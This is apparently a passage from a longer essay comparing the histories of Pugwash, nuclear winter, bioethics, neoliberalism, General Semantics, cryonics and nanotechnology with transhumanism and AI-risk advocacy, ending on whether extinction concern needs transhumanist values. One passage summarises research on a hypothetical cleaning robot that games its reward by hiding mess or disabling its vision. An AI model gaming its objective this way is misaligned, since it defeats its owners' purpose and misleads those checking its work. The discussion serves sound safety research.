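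*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how three of them publicly distanced the conferences from Eaton in a 1960 letter to the *Bulletin*. The organisation's leaders later cut ties with Eaton, a rich patron, to protect their standing, and the organisation had recurrent money problems afterwards.

Historians disagree about how much the Pugwash conferences achieved. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an entry on an effective altruist wiki, cites a literature review that found relatively strong evidence that the conferences played a key role in two treaties, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 agreement to limit missile defences. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, call the organisation's impact on world politics "modest".

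Both assessments may be fair. When official relations were bad, the conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists somewhere to work out technical problems, which helps governments that already want a treaty. It is harder to show that the scientists made governments want one. Many other people also pressed for disarmament. Russell helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a mass protest movement, and Martin Luther King campaigned against the bomb.

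### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan took a bigger risk with his scientific reputation in 1983. He and four colleagues had written a paper on nuclear winter that *Science* was going to publish. On 30 October, before it appeared, he warned of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species" in a cover story for *Parade*, a popular Sunday magazine. He also organised a conference on the biological effects of nuclear war with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had written a bestseller about overpopulation.

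Other scientists objected to the model and to the publicity. Beard and Bronson concede that the model looked primitive even then, and researchers still argue about how much cooling a limited nuclear war would cause. Sagan's decision to announce the results in the popular press before other scientists could read them was more controversial.

Beard and Bronson nevertheless credit the campaign with helping to stir up opposition to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, inspiring a Soviet pause in nuclear testing in 1985, and keeping both sides negotiating over cuts to their largest missiles. Their best evidence is that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence". This shows that the warning reached someone who could act on it, but a compliment at a diplomatic meeting is weak evidence of why Soviet policy changed. Gorbachev had other reasons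 to want fewer missiles, including a failing economy.

Sagan broke a rule of scientific etiquette by going to the public early, and this seems to have helped his cause. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also went to the public early, and scientists in neighbouring fields turned against them. Sagan had two advantages. He was already an eminent planetary scientist, known for his work on atmospheres, and he had a paper that critics could examine within weeks. A campaigner with neither advantage would be unwise to copy him.

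### Bioethics

Unlike the atomic scientists, who were experts on the thing they warned about, the first bioethicists were not doctors. Many were philosophers and theologians, yet they took over medical ethics in the United States within about twenty years. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how this happened. Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how to build up research on the risks of AI.

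For decades people assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s and 1970s, heart transplants raised new questions about life and death, and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, revived concerns about consent. Most doctors saw the ensuing debate as a distraction from their work. Muehlhauser relies on the historian Robert Baker, who blames the American Medical Association because it left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles privately from 1903 until the 1970s, so nobody could speak for the profession. Judges and government commissions therefore turned to people at a few new research centres who had been studying these questions full time.

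The results were striking:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics committee | 4.3% (1983 survey) | 60% (1985) |
| Medical schools with a compulsory course in medical ethics | None (1972) | 84% (1984) |

The 1983 survey covered more than 400 hospitals, all with over 200 beds, and the 1985 figure may not cover exactly the same kind of hospital, but the rise in those two years is too large to dismiss. A presidential commission had encouraged the rise by publishing a model law for setting up committees, and in 1988 the main accrediting body began to require a committee or an equivalent.

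The medical schools had no textbooks for their new ethics courses, because there had been no demand for such books until then. Teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two early members of one of the new centres, so a generation of doctors learned the outsiders' way of thinking about ethics.

It was also cheap. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, mostly on ordinary things such as centres, fellowships and workshops. He thinks they were lucky to get such a large effect.

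European doctors were using the same new technologies as their American counterparts, but their professional bodies had never given up medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated over euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. The British health service restricted dialysis to younger patients and avoided a public argument about it. Baker concludes that would-be bioethicists in Europe remained "second-tier authorities". American bioethicists therefore probably owed their success more to the gap that American doctors had left in medical ethics than to the new technologies or the quality of their own arguments.

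### Neoliberalism

Neoliberals had to wait much longer for influence, because governments were already listening to other economists. Neoliberals favour free trade, privatisation, deregulation and a limited state. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss how to revive these ideas in an age of central planning. The Second World War interrupted their work, and in 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue it.

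Hayek urged his allies to ignore short-term politics and not to be afraid of sounding utopian. He wanted them to win over academics first, then the journalists and think-tank analysts who pass ideas on to everyone else. For about 25 years most Western governments kept following John Maynard Keynes, who had taught them to manage their economies through taxes and public spending. Then in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and the international system of fixed exchange rates broke down. Politicians wanted an alternative, and the neoliberals had one ready. By 1980 Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had won elections, and Hayek and his ally Milton Friedman had won Nobel prizes.

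Effective altruists have looked to this story for lessons because it suggests that a small group with unpopular ideas can win if it is patient and takes universities seriously. Muehlhauser accepts the outline but thinks the usual version leaves out what may be the biggest single reason for the movement's success. Neoliberal policies could be expected to benefit large companies and rich people, who had the money to promote them and did so aggressively from the 1970s. Hayek's strategy could therefore fail, even if followed perfectly, for a group whose ideas make nobody richer.

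The American environmental movement shows that a movement can succeed without such funders. Environmentalists often obstructed big business projects, and many of the benefits they sought went to wild animals or to people not yet born. Foundations helped with the early costs, but the movement depended mainly on its many ordinary members. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. In Gallup polling, the share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Muehlhauser sees little sign that anybody planned this.

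### General Semantics

Korzybski's movement is the closest of the four to transhumanism in its ideas and the least successful. Korzybski was a Polish nobleman who came out of the First World War with lifelong injuries and a determination to prevent another war. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), he argued that humans differ from animals because they can pass knowledge from one generation to the next, which he called time-binding. In his view, science grows geometrically, like money at compound interest, because each generation of scientists builds on everything its predecessors knew, while law and politics improve only arithmetically, by about the same small amount each generation.

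The gap would widen quickly. If science and law both start at 1, and science doubles each generation while law gains 1, after ten generations science reaches 1,024 and law reaches 11. Korzybski thought the growing strain between the two eventually leads to wars and revolutions, through which people violently bring their institutions up to date. As weapons improved, civilisation would be less and less able to survive these upheavals. He proposed making social progress as fast as scientific progress by applying the methods of mathematics and engineering to human affairs. He spent the following decade developing General Semantics, a system for training people to reason better, particularly about the relation between words and the things they describe.

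Korzybski was looking for the common cause of civilisational disasters eight decades before Bostrom's paper. He was more worried about collapse than extinction, but a permanent collapse counts as an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition. Modern rationalists, who also hope to make the world safer by teaching people to think clearly, have claimed him as a forerunner.

The Second World War began with the invasion of Korzybski's native Poland, 18 years after his book came out. He died in 1950, and his movement largely faded away over the next few decades. His death is an obvious explanation, since the system was so much his own work, but the movement was also weak because no profession had to use General Semantics and no court or hospital needed an expert in it. If an accrediting body had required every school to employ such an expert, the movement might easily have survived his death.

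### How the transhumanist societies compare

The table gives a rough judgement of each movement.

| Movement | Members belonged to the relevant profession | Authority was vacant | Funders stood to gain | Outlived its founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Bioethicists | No | Yes, in the United States | No | Yes |
| Neoliberals | Yes | Not until the 1970s | Yes | Yes |
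| General Semantics | No | Doubtful | No obvious group | For a few decades |
| Transhumanist societies | Mostly no | Yes, for existential risk in general | Some did, from the technologies | Too early to say |

The transhumanist movement had little professional standing. The Federation of American Scientists was small, but senators had reason to listen to it because its members had built the bomb. The World Transhumanist Association was open to anyone who sympathised, so officials could not judge a person's expertise from membership. Bostrom and Sandberg got their standing from Oxford. AI researchers who warn about AI today are in much the same position as the physicists of 1945 and don't need a transhumanist society to get a hearing.

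Outsiders who start from the survival of humanity, as Bostrom did, have one advantage over scientists who feel responsible for a dangerous technology. The scientists naturally concentrate on controlling it, while the outsiders have more reason to ask what would help if control failed. Beard and Torres note that concerned scientists have often opposed measures such as civil defence and famine relief. Some doubted that the measures would work, and some seem to have feared that preparing for a disaster would weaken the case for preventing it.

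The transhumanists' position in 2002 looked a lot like that of the first bioethicists. Their best opportunity was that they had found a subject no profession claimed. But courts and commissions began asking bioethicists for help almost as soon as they had set up their centres, whereas no government was looking for a specialist in existential risk when Bostrom published his paper. By the time officials did want advice, they could get it from university institutes and AI safety organisations. Moreover, only existential risk as a whole was unclaimed. Biologists already studied ageing and chemists already studied molecules, so in those subjects transhumanists were challenging an established profession.

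Funding was an unusual obstacle for the transhumanist societies because some of the movement's rich supporters could profit from the technologies but not from preventing disasters. Peter Thiel paid for Yudkowsky's conference on AI and also invested in DeepMind, and only the investment could make him money. The societies also lacked a mass membership, which gave environmentalists an alternative to rich donors.

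Funders with a financial stake in a movement's cause can be a burden to it. Muehlhauser describes how American conservatives in the 1970s set up law firms to defend free markets, but the businessmen who supported the firms abandoned free-market principles whenever government help suited their companies. In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz told conservative foundations that depending on these businessmen was damaging the movement's moral reputation. Many of the foundations moved their money to new organisations, which did much better. People who warn about AI while taking money from investors in AI companies might have similar trouble.

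The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, while the World Transhumanist Association continues as Humanity+. The Future of Humanity Institute lasted 19 years, all with Bostrom as director. The study of existential risk did better than any of these organisations, because former colleagues and admirers had started centres elsewhere. Something similar happened among the conservative lawyers. Their historian, Steven Teles, found that the important changes came from new organisations and that the old ones adapted much later, if at all. On that evidence, it was normal for the movement to succeed through successor communities that dropped the transhumanist name, even if this left the original societies with little to do.

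The four variables leave out contact with potential recruits, which the transhumanists handled well. Frickel and Gross (2005) argue in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* that such movements do better when members have places to spend time with people who might join. The atomic scientists had the army's laboratories, and the transhumanists had mailing lists and conferences. Frickel and Gross also think a movement has to present its ideas in a way that appeals to people already working in the field. Transhumanists were much weaker at this, since few AI researchers or virologists in 2002 were wondering how to reach a posthuman condition.

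### Why these comparisons prove little

Four variables that can each be present or absent give 16 possible combinations, and four movements can cover at most four of them. Only General Semantics clearly failed, and it differed from the successful movements in several ways at once, so nobody can tell from this sample which difference was decisive. Survival beyond a founder is especially hard to interpret because it may be a result of success rather than a cause. A successful movement attracts ambitious young people, who can then run it when the founder dies.

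The choice of cases also favours movements that succeeded. A meeting of 26 scholars in 1938 is famous because of what happened in the 1980s. Other small societies with equally patient founders must have met in the same decade and left nothing for historians to study. Muehlhauser says he picked his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as he saw it in 2016, and partly because good histories were available. He looked at bioethics fairly thoroughly, but warns that his impressions of the other fields are "even more likely to be mistaken".

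In Muehlhauser's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Frickel says that single case studies don't produce general knowledge and that he wants systematic comparisons across disciplines and countries. He and Gross deliberately included movements that failed. Even so, a critic on the social science blog Understanding Society complains in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) that they mostly list conditions that make success more likely and say little about how those conditions produce it. The same complaint applies to the table above. Explaining how an accreditation rule got bioethicists into hospitals is more convincing than observing that they had a vacancy to fill. Bioethics is the strongest of the four cases because the contrast between America and Europe shows what happened when one of the conditions was missing.

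Outside events may matter more than any of the variables. Hiroshima made people listen to the physicists, Tuskegee to the bioethicists, and the economic crisis of the 1970s to the neoliberals. None of these groups arranged the event, but each could do something to be ready for it, with people officials would trust and a proposal they could use. For existential risk, the nearest equivalent so far may be the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which quickly got ministers and newspapers discussing powerful AI. By then the people with proposals ready were mostly in AI safety organisations and university institutes, and the transhumanist societies had little part in what followed.

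## How cryonics and molecular nanotechnology lost the support of neighbouring scientists

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had closer ties to transhumanism than the atomic scientists or the bioethicists did, because they shared people with it. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, was president of the cryonics company Alcor when its magazine, Cryonics (2018), reported a change of attitude among its old opponents. Ralph Merkle, who sat on the magazine's editorial board, had also modelled the chemistry that Eric Drexler's nanotechnology would need. Both movements depended on established scientists for expertise and credibility, but those scientists ended up working to exclude them.

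Muehlhauser suspects that the cryonics and molecular nanotechnology movements were partly to blame for losing the support of neighbouring scientists. If he is right, people who warn about AI could avoid the same loss by behaving better. But good behaviour would not have helped the two movements much if the scientists objected mainly because the ideas were weak.

### Cryonics and its early failures

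Cryonicists store the body or head of a legally dead person in liquid nitrogen, hoping that doctors in the distant future can repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient. *Cryonics in the Courtroom* traces the movement to the American physicist Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* first appeared in 1962. Half a century later, by Muehlhauser's count, companies such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people.

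Perry (1992), writing for a cryonics magazine, counted 17 documented cryonic freezings up to 1973, and all but one ended in failure. The exception is James Bedford, frozen in 1967, whose son looked after the body for about two decades before handing it over to Alcor. Most of the others depended on relatives who stopped paying for liquid nitrogen.

The worst case was at Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles, where Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California kept bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery. Nine people thawed there. Newspapers reported this in 1979, and a court later found Nelson liable for fraud.

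### The break with the cryobiologists

Cryobiologists study what cold does to living tissue, and freeze things they know how to thaw, such as embryos and blood cells. The fullest account of their quarrel with cryonics is *Cold War*, by a leading cryonicist, Darwin (1991). He calls himself one of the "generals" and tells readers to treat his history with suspicion.

According to Darwin, cryobiologists and cryonicists were on good terms at first. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who later became known for comparing revival to turning hamburger back into a cow, gave a New York cryonics group practical advice by telephone on how to freeze its first patient. Other cryobiologists took research money from cryonicists, and five still sat on their scientific advisory council in March 1969. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all of the council's cryobiologists to resign. One of them,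 Armand Karow, told Darwin he believed his ties to cryonicists had kept him off the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology*.

Relations between cryobiologists and cryonicists got much worse around 1980. Darwin says that Harold Meryman, then president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for whole bodies, and that the company stopped selling to cryonicists for nearly a decade. His source is one anonymous manager at the company. Another cryobiologist wrote to California's funeral regulators urging them to stop a "gruesome practice, or rather cult". In 1982 the society adopted a bylaw that let its board refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

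The evidence for the bylaw is much stronger than for the boycott, because the documents survive. A blog post, *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), collects them, though its author found them all on Alcor's website. They show that the cryobiologists had a reasonable argument. In a draft from September 1981, Meryman accepted that people may do what they like with their own bodies, but argued that scientists could learn nothing from freezing a corpse and storing it indefinitely. He thought anyone who wanted to revive frozen mammals should do the patient research first. He added that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on being frozen "borders more on fraud than either faith or science".

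After Darwin threatened legal action, the society dropped the word "fraud". Its final statement called cryonics "an act of faith, not science". Of about 395 members, 46% voted, and 93% of those approved the statement, so support for it extended well beyond a few officers.

The most revealing document is a private letter that Peter Mazur, a director of the society, wrote to its lawyer in about 1986, which Darwin reprints. Mazur was asking how to keep "body-freezers" out without getting sued, so he had little reason to pretend. He wanted them out because he thought their approach had no scientific validity, feared the effects of media attention, disliked their charging clients, and worried that respectable members would leave.

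The society removed the bylaw in December 2017. Its current statement, from 2018, is more polite but makes much the same point, describing cryonics as "speculation or hope, not science".

### Drexler's assemblers

Chemists normally make things by mixing enormous numbers of molecules and letting them collide. Drexler proposed machines, which he called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together exactly where the designer wanted each reaction to happen. Living cells already do something similar when they build proteins piece by piece.

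An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. In Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), an example machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. Self-replication would make manufacturing extremely cheap, but it also led to the "grey goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the living world to make more of themselves. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) describes the book as a mixture of enormous benefits, devastating threats and the claim that the technology was coming anyway. Drexler's Foresight Institute existed to prepare people for the technology.

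The dates matter for judging what went wrong. Most of these come from Granqvist and Laurila's chronology of the field.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Drexler publishes a technical paper on molecular engineering |
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* brings the idea to the public |
| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, a technical book, and testifies to Congress |
| 1995 | The chemist Richard Smalley gives a keynote speech at Foresight's conference |
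| 1998 | The National Science Foundation sponsors a forum alongside Foresight's conference |
| 2000 | President Clinton announces the National Nanotechnology Initiative; Bill Joy publishes his warning in *Wired* |
| 2001 | Smalley attacks the idea of assemblers in *Scientific American* |
| 2003 | Smalley and Drexler debate in print; Congress passes a nanotechnology act |

Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was not predisposed to oppose Drexler. In their exchange, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he wrote that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was the "trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology.

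Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that assemblers, like enzymes, would work without them.

Smalley then asked what would do the enzyme's job. Real enzymes work in water, he argued, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together precisely enough to prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this was fantasy. He argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would probably work reliably this way.

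Neither man had an experiment that settled their dispute. Drexler was right that Smalley had begun by attacking something Drexler hadn't proposed, but Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley wanted working chemistry. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, reviewed Drexler's idea in 2006. According to Drexler's summary, it found that his analysis rested on accepted science but that only experiments could answer the critical questions.

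### Where the money went

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, according to Lane and Kalil (2005), and proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in a year. Muehlhauser mistakenly writes that President Bush created the initiative in 2003. By the time Clinton announced it, officials were using "nanotechnology" for almost any work on structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, which included much existing chemistry, physics and materials science.

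Drexler's supporters hoped that the 2003 act would at least pay for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was possible. An earlier version of the bill called for one, but late in the process somebody changed its subject to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already do. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, gave a different explanation, saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*).

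Fifty years after the Richard Feynman lecture that Drexler claimed as his inspiration, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. In a comment on the article, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that chemists had hijacked the federal nanotechnology initiative. He thought it had probably funded some work on using microscopes to carry out reactions one at a time, which had turned out harder and less useful than people expected.

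### The grey goo warning

Popular writing spread the warning widely. Shortly before the debate, Smalley spoke to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Almost half of the writers assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most feared what would happen as the machines spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. But few of the chemists who would have had to act on the warning accepted it.

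Scientists also had a practical reason to dislike Drexler's ideas. Smalley feared that talk of disaster would turn the public against the whole field, but Drexler argued that America and its allies had to develop the technology first because hostile governments might abuse it. His warning was therefore also a request for research money, which made it easy for rivals to dismiss the danger along with the proposal.

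Within a year, Drexler himself was playing down grey goo. In an article with Chris Phoenix, he argued that factories which don't replicate would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that the scare had diverted attention from serious issues such as competition between states. Granqvist and Laurila find that the Foresight Institute similarly shifted its focus after 2000 from self-replicating machines to the benefits of nanotechnology.

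Some of this was progress, since people should drop a scenario if they find good reasons to think it unlikely. But deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, which Bostrom had put at the top of his list of sudden catastrophes in 2002, also faded from public debate, even though that risk never depended on an accident with goo. Congress did pay for studies of nanotechnology's ethical and social effects, and other researchers studied health and safety. Research on whether tiny particles harm the lungs is sensible, but it doesn't help protect anyone from a self-replicating weapon.

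### Muehlhauser's explanation and its rivals

Muehlhauser hypothesises that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. He thinks those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research, and that some wrongly suspected the attention was bringing in a lot of money, so they tried to keep the advocates out of their field. But he says the weakness of the advocates' claims might entirely explain the slow growth of both technologies, and he is very unsure whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference.

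There is good evidence that publicity annoyed the cryobiologists. Mazur mentioned it in his letter, and David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs, complained in 1989 that journalists ignored his serious work in favour of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers". The public also confused the two groups. Darwin says people often telephoned cryobiologists to ask about cryonics, so the scientists had to keep explaining that they weren't involved in it.

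The evidence on disparagement is much weaker, at least for cryonics. Darwin insists that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1980s, several years after the society had begun to exclude cryonicists. He has an interest in saying so, but Mazur didn't mention insults either.

The order of events in nanotechnology also does not fit the hypothesis very well. Drexler published a technical paper five years before his popular book, although it was theory and not laboratory work. Some scientists always thought him a crank, but Smalley was still speaking at Foresight's conference nine years after the book came out, and he did not attack publicly until 2001. That is a long delay if popular outreach caused the break.

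The timing is more consistent with competition for money. Relations collapsed after the government had begun spending hundreds of millions of dollars on nanotechnology and Joy's article had made the dangers famous. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blames a coalition of researchers who feared that public concern would threaten their funding. He was hardly neutral, but the industry group's lobbying supports his account. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, also treat the debate as part of a struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation.

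Money also mattered in cryonics, but because there was so little of it. Darwin reports that Ettinger and another early organiser, Saul Kent, were convinced that cryobiologists would have helped, or at least kept quiet, if the movement could have funded their research. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to test and improve the freezing methods, but the cryonicists couldn't afford to accept.

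The remaining possibility is that the claims were too weak. Darwin replies that scientists sometimes tolerate an unlikely goal. In the 1970s, people with spinal injuries raised money for research into a cure, although most doctors thought the spinal cord could never regenerate. Researchers gladly took the money, and nobody jeered. But Darwin concedes that the patients were paying only for research, whereas cryonicists were already freezing people. A cryobiologist could be open-minded about the science and still object to freezing people, especially after Chatsworth.

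Jones's comparison between countries comes close to testing whether American hostility held back molecular nanotechnology. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the feud over Drexler's ideas was irrelevant in countries such as China, Korea and Japan, where researchers simply followed the technology. If American hostility had been the main obstacle, assemblers should have made more progress elsewhere, but Jones saw no sign of this. He argued that shrinking a factory is the wrong approach because the physics of very small things in water is so unlike ordinary mechanics.

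There is no similar test for cryonics. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* attributes the shortage of research partly to the society's discouragement, but it relies on Alcor for this claim. Opinion may be shifting a little. The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, mentions surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that memories could survive preservation. However, reviving anybody would require much more than preserving their memories.

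Muehlhauser's account conflates why the two technologies made little progress with why scientists opposed them so bitterly. The weakness of the claims is probably the main reason for the lack of progress, but it does not explain the bitterness well, because scientists routinely ignore weak ideas. They fought these two because the publicity, the scandals and the competition for funds made the ideas a threat to their own work.

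### Why AI risk went differently

At first, most AI researchers also dismissed the people who warned about their field. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American association for AI research doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

AI risk also attracted publicity early. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a popular success in 2014, and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Newspapers illustrated such stories with pictures of killer robots. If Muehlhauser's hypothesis is right, AI researchers should have been preparing to exclude someone from the field.

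In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico with Bostrom and others who worried about AI's long-term effects. The organisers kept the press away. An open letter followed, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but didn't mention extinction. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and some of the most respected people in machine learning. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects.

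The next year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described accidents that machine learning researchers could study straight away, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or disable its vision. They also discussed how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how to let it explore safely, and how to make it cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They argued that all of these problems could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

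This was almost the reverse of how cryonicists and nanotechnologists had gone about things, but better manners alone don't explain the difference, because cryonicists tried joint work too. From the late 1970s Jerry Leaf, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to open a dialogue with the Society for Cryobiology. In 1985 he and his colleagues presented experiments on cooling dogs, which had nothing directly to do with freezing the dead. Darwin says that the audience received the work well and that two of the society's officers defended it. By then, though, a good experiment and a friendly approach weren't enough, and the board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the work.

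The people who worried about AI had several advantages over Leaf. They brought grants with them, whereas Drexler's warnings had threatened other researchers' funding. They also had allies in the field, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote its standard textbook and shared their concern, and DeepMind's founders, who had known them for years. Above all, many AI researchers were themselves trying to build very capable machines. A chemist could dismiss grey goo by saying that assemblers were impossible, but an AI researcher who said the same about human-level AI was giving up on the field's original ambition. Human-level AI also became harder to dismiss each year after 2012, when deep learning began to produce striking results.

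So the conference and the paper probably sped up a change that technical progress would eventually have forced. They gave sympathetic researchers something respectable to work on before the danger was obvious. In 2016, a student could write a thesis about a robot that exploits flaws in its reward function without defending the idea of superintelligence to a supervisor.

Some of the original concern was lost, since a researcher could spend a career on cleaning robots and never think about extinction. But the small problem resembles the large one. A system that follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose is a nuisance when it cleans floors and could be catastrophic when it is much cleverer than its owners. Research on the harmless case may therefore help with the dangerous one, whereas studying the toxicity of nanoparticles could never have helped with grey goo.

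## Whether concern about extinction depends on transhumanist values

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave AI researchers work they could do without thinking about extinction. Some critics believe that concern about extinction is much harder to separate from transhumanism than such work is. They argue that Bostrom and his successors built their own values into the idea of existential risk, so anyone who accepts the idea also accepts the values. If they are right, this concern can spread only as far as transhumanism, which has never had many followers.

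### What Bostrom counted as a disaster

Bostrom sorts existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. His definitions of the last three refer to posthumans, beings with far greater capacities than any present human has.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A terrorist releases an engineered virus |
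| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One mind, copied onto a computer, takes over and stops others from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value | Competition drives out anyone who spends resources on play |

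Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes outcomes that kill nobody. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp imagine humans living sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition this is an existential disaster, as is a nuclear war that leaves no survivors. He didn't say the two were equally bad, but his rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding every existential disaster, treats them alike. Cremer and Kemp suspect, probably rightly, that most people would disagree.

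Bostrom's shrieks are even further from the ordinary fear of extinction. He considered the view that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a major existential risk, because most of those people would have died by then unless life extension or cryonics saved them. He left open whether to accept the view.

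Concern about bangs, Bostrom's term for sudden disasters that cause extinction, depends much less on transhumanist values. His list of bangs includes nuclear war, natural disease and asteroids, and he said he assumed only that it is not worse to be alive. He thought a crunch, in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman, was much less likely than a bang, and he advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. His definition of existential risk does have a transhumanist part, but most of the dangers he ranked highest would alarm people who had never heard of posthumans.

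### Three claims and some arithmetic

People who warn about existential risk may be claiming that human extinction would be very bad, that it is fairly likely, or that losing a posthuman future would be comparably bad even if humanity survived. Only the last claim depends on transhumanist values, and the first two are enough to justify a great deal of concern.

The world has about 8 billion people, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. This calculation excludes people who haven't been born yet. A policy that reduced the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million expected lives. If it cost $8 billion, that would be $1,000 per life, which most governments would consider very good value.

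Counting future people makes the number of lives at stake enormous. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. They also cite Bostrom's estimate that our descendants could run about 10³⁸ simulated people per century if they colonised the surrounding supercluster of galaxies and turned its matter into computers. The table multiplies each figure by the chance of extinction.

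| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss of future people on Earth | Expected loss of simulated people, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10¹³ | 10³⁵ |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million | 10²⁹ |

If the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a hundred, the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to act. The expected number of those deaths falls to eight if the chance is one in a billion, and someone who wanted a worldwide effort to prevent extinction would then have to appeal to future generations. That appeal could still rest on ordinary people living on Earth, without mentioning simulations.

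Few people seem to rely on such tiny chances. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay defending the communities that worry about AI, Ozy Brennan points out that people who have reorganised their lives around the danger generally expect powerful AI well before 2100. Brennan concludes that they disagree with their critics about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan is mostly right, but philosophy matters more as the chances get smaller. Brennan cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today would worry more about the many people climate change will harm even if humanity survives, whereas a longtermist might reasonably focus on the small chance of extinction.

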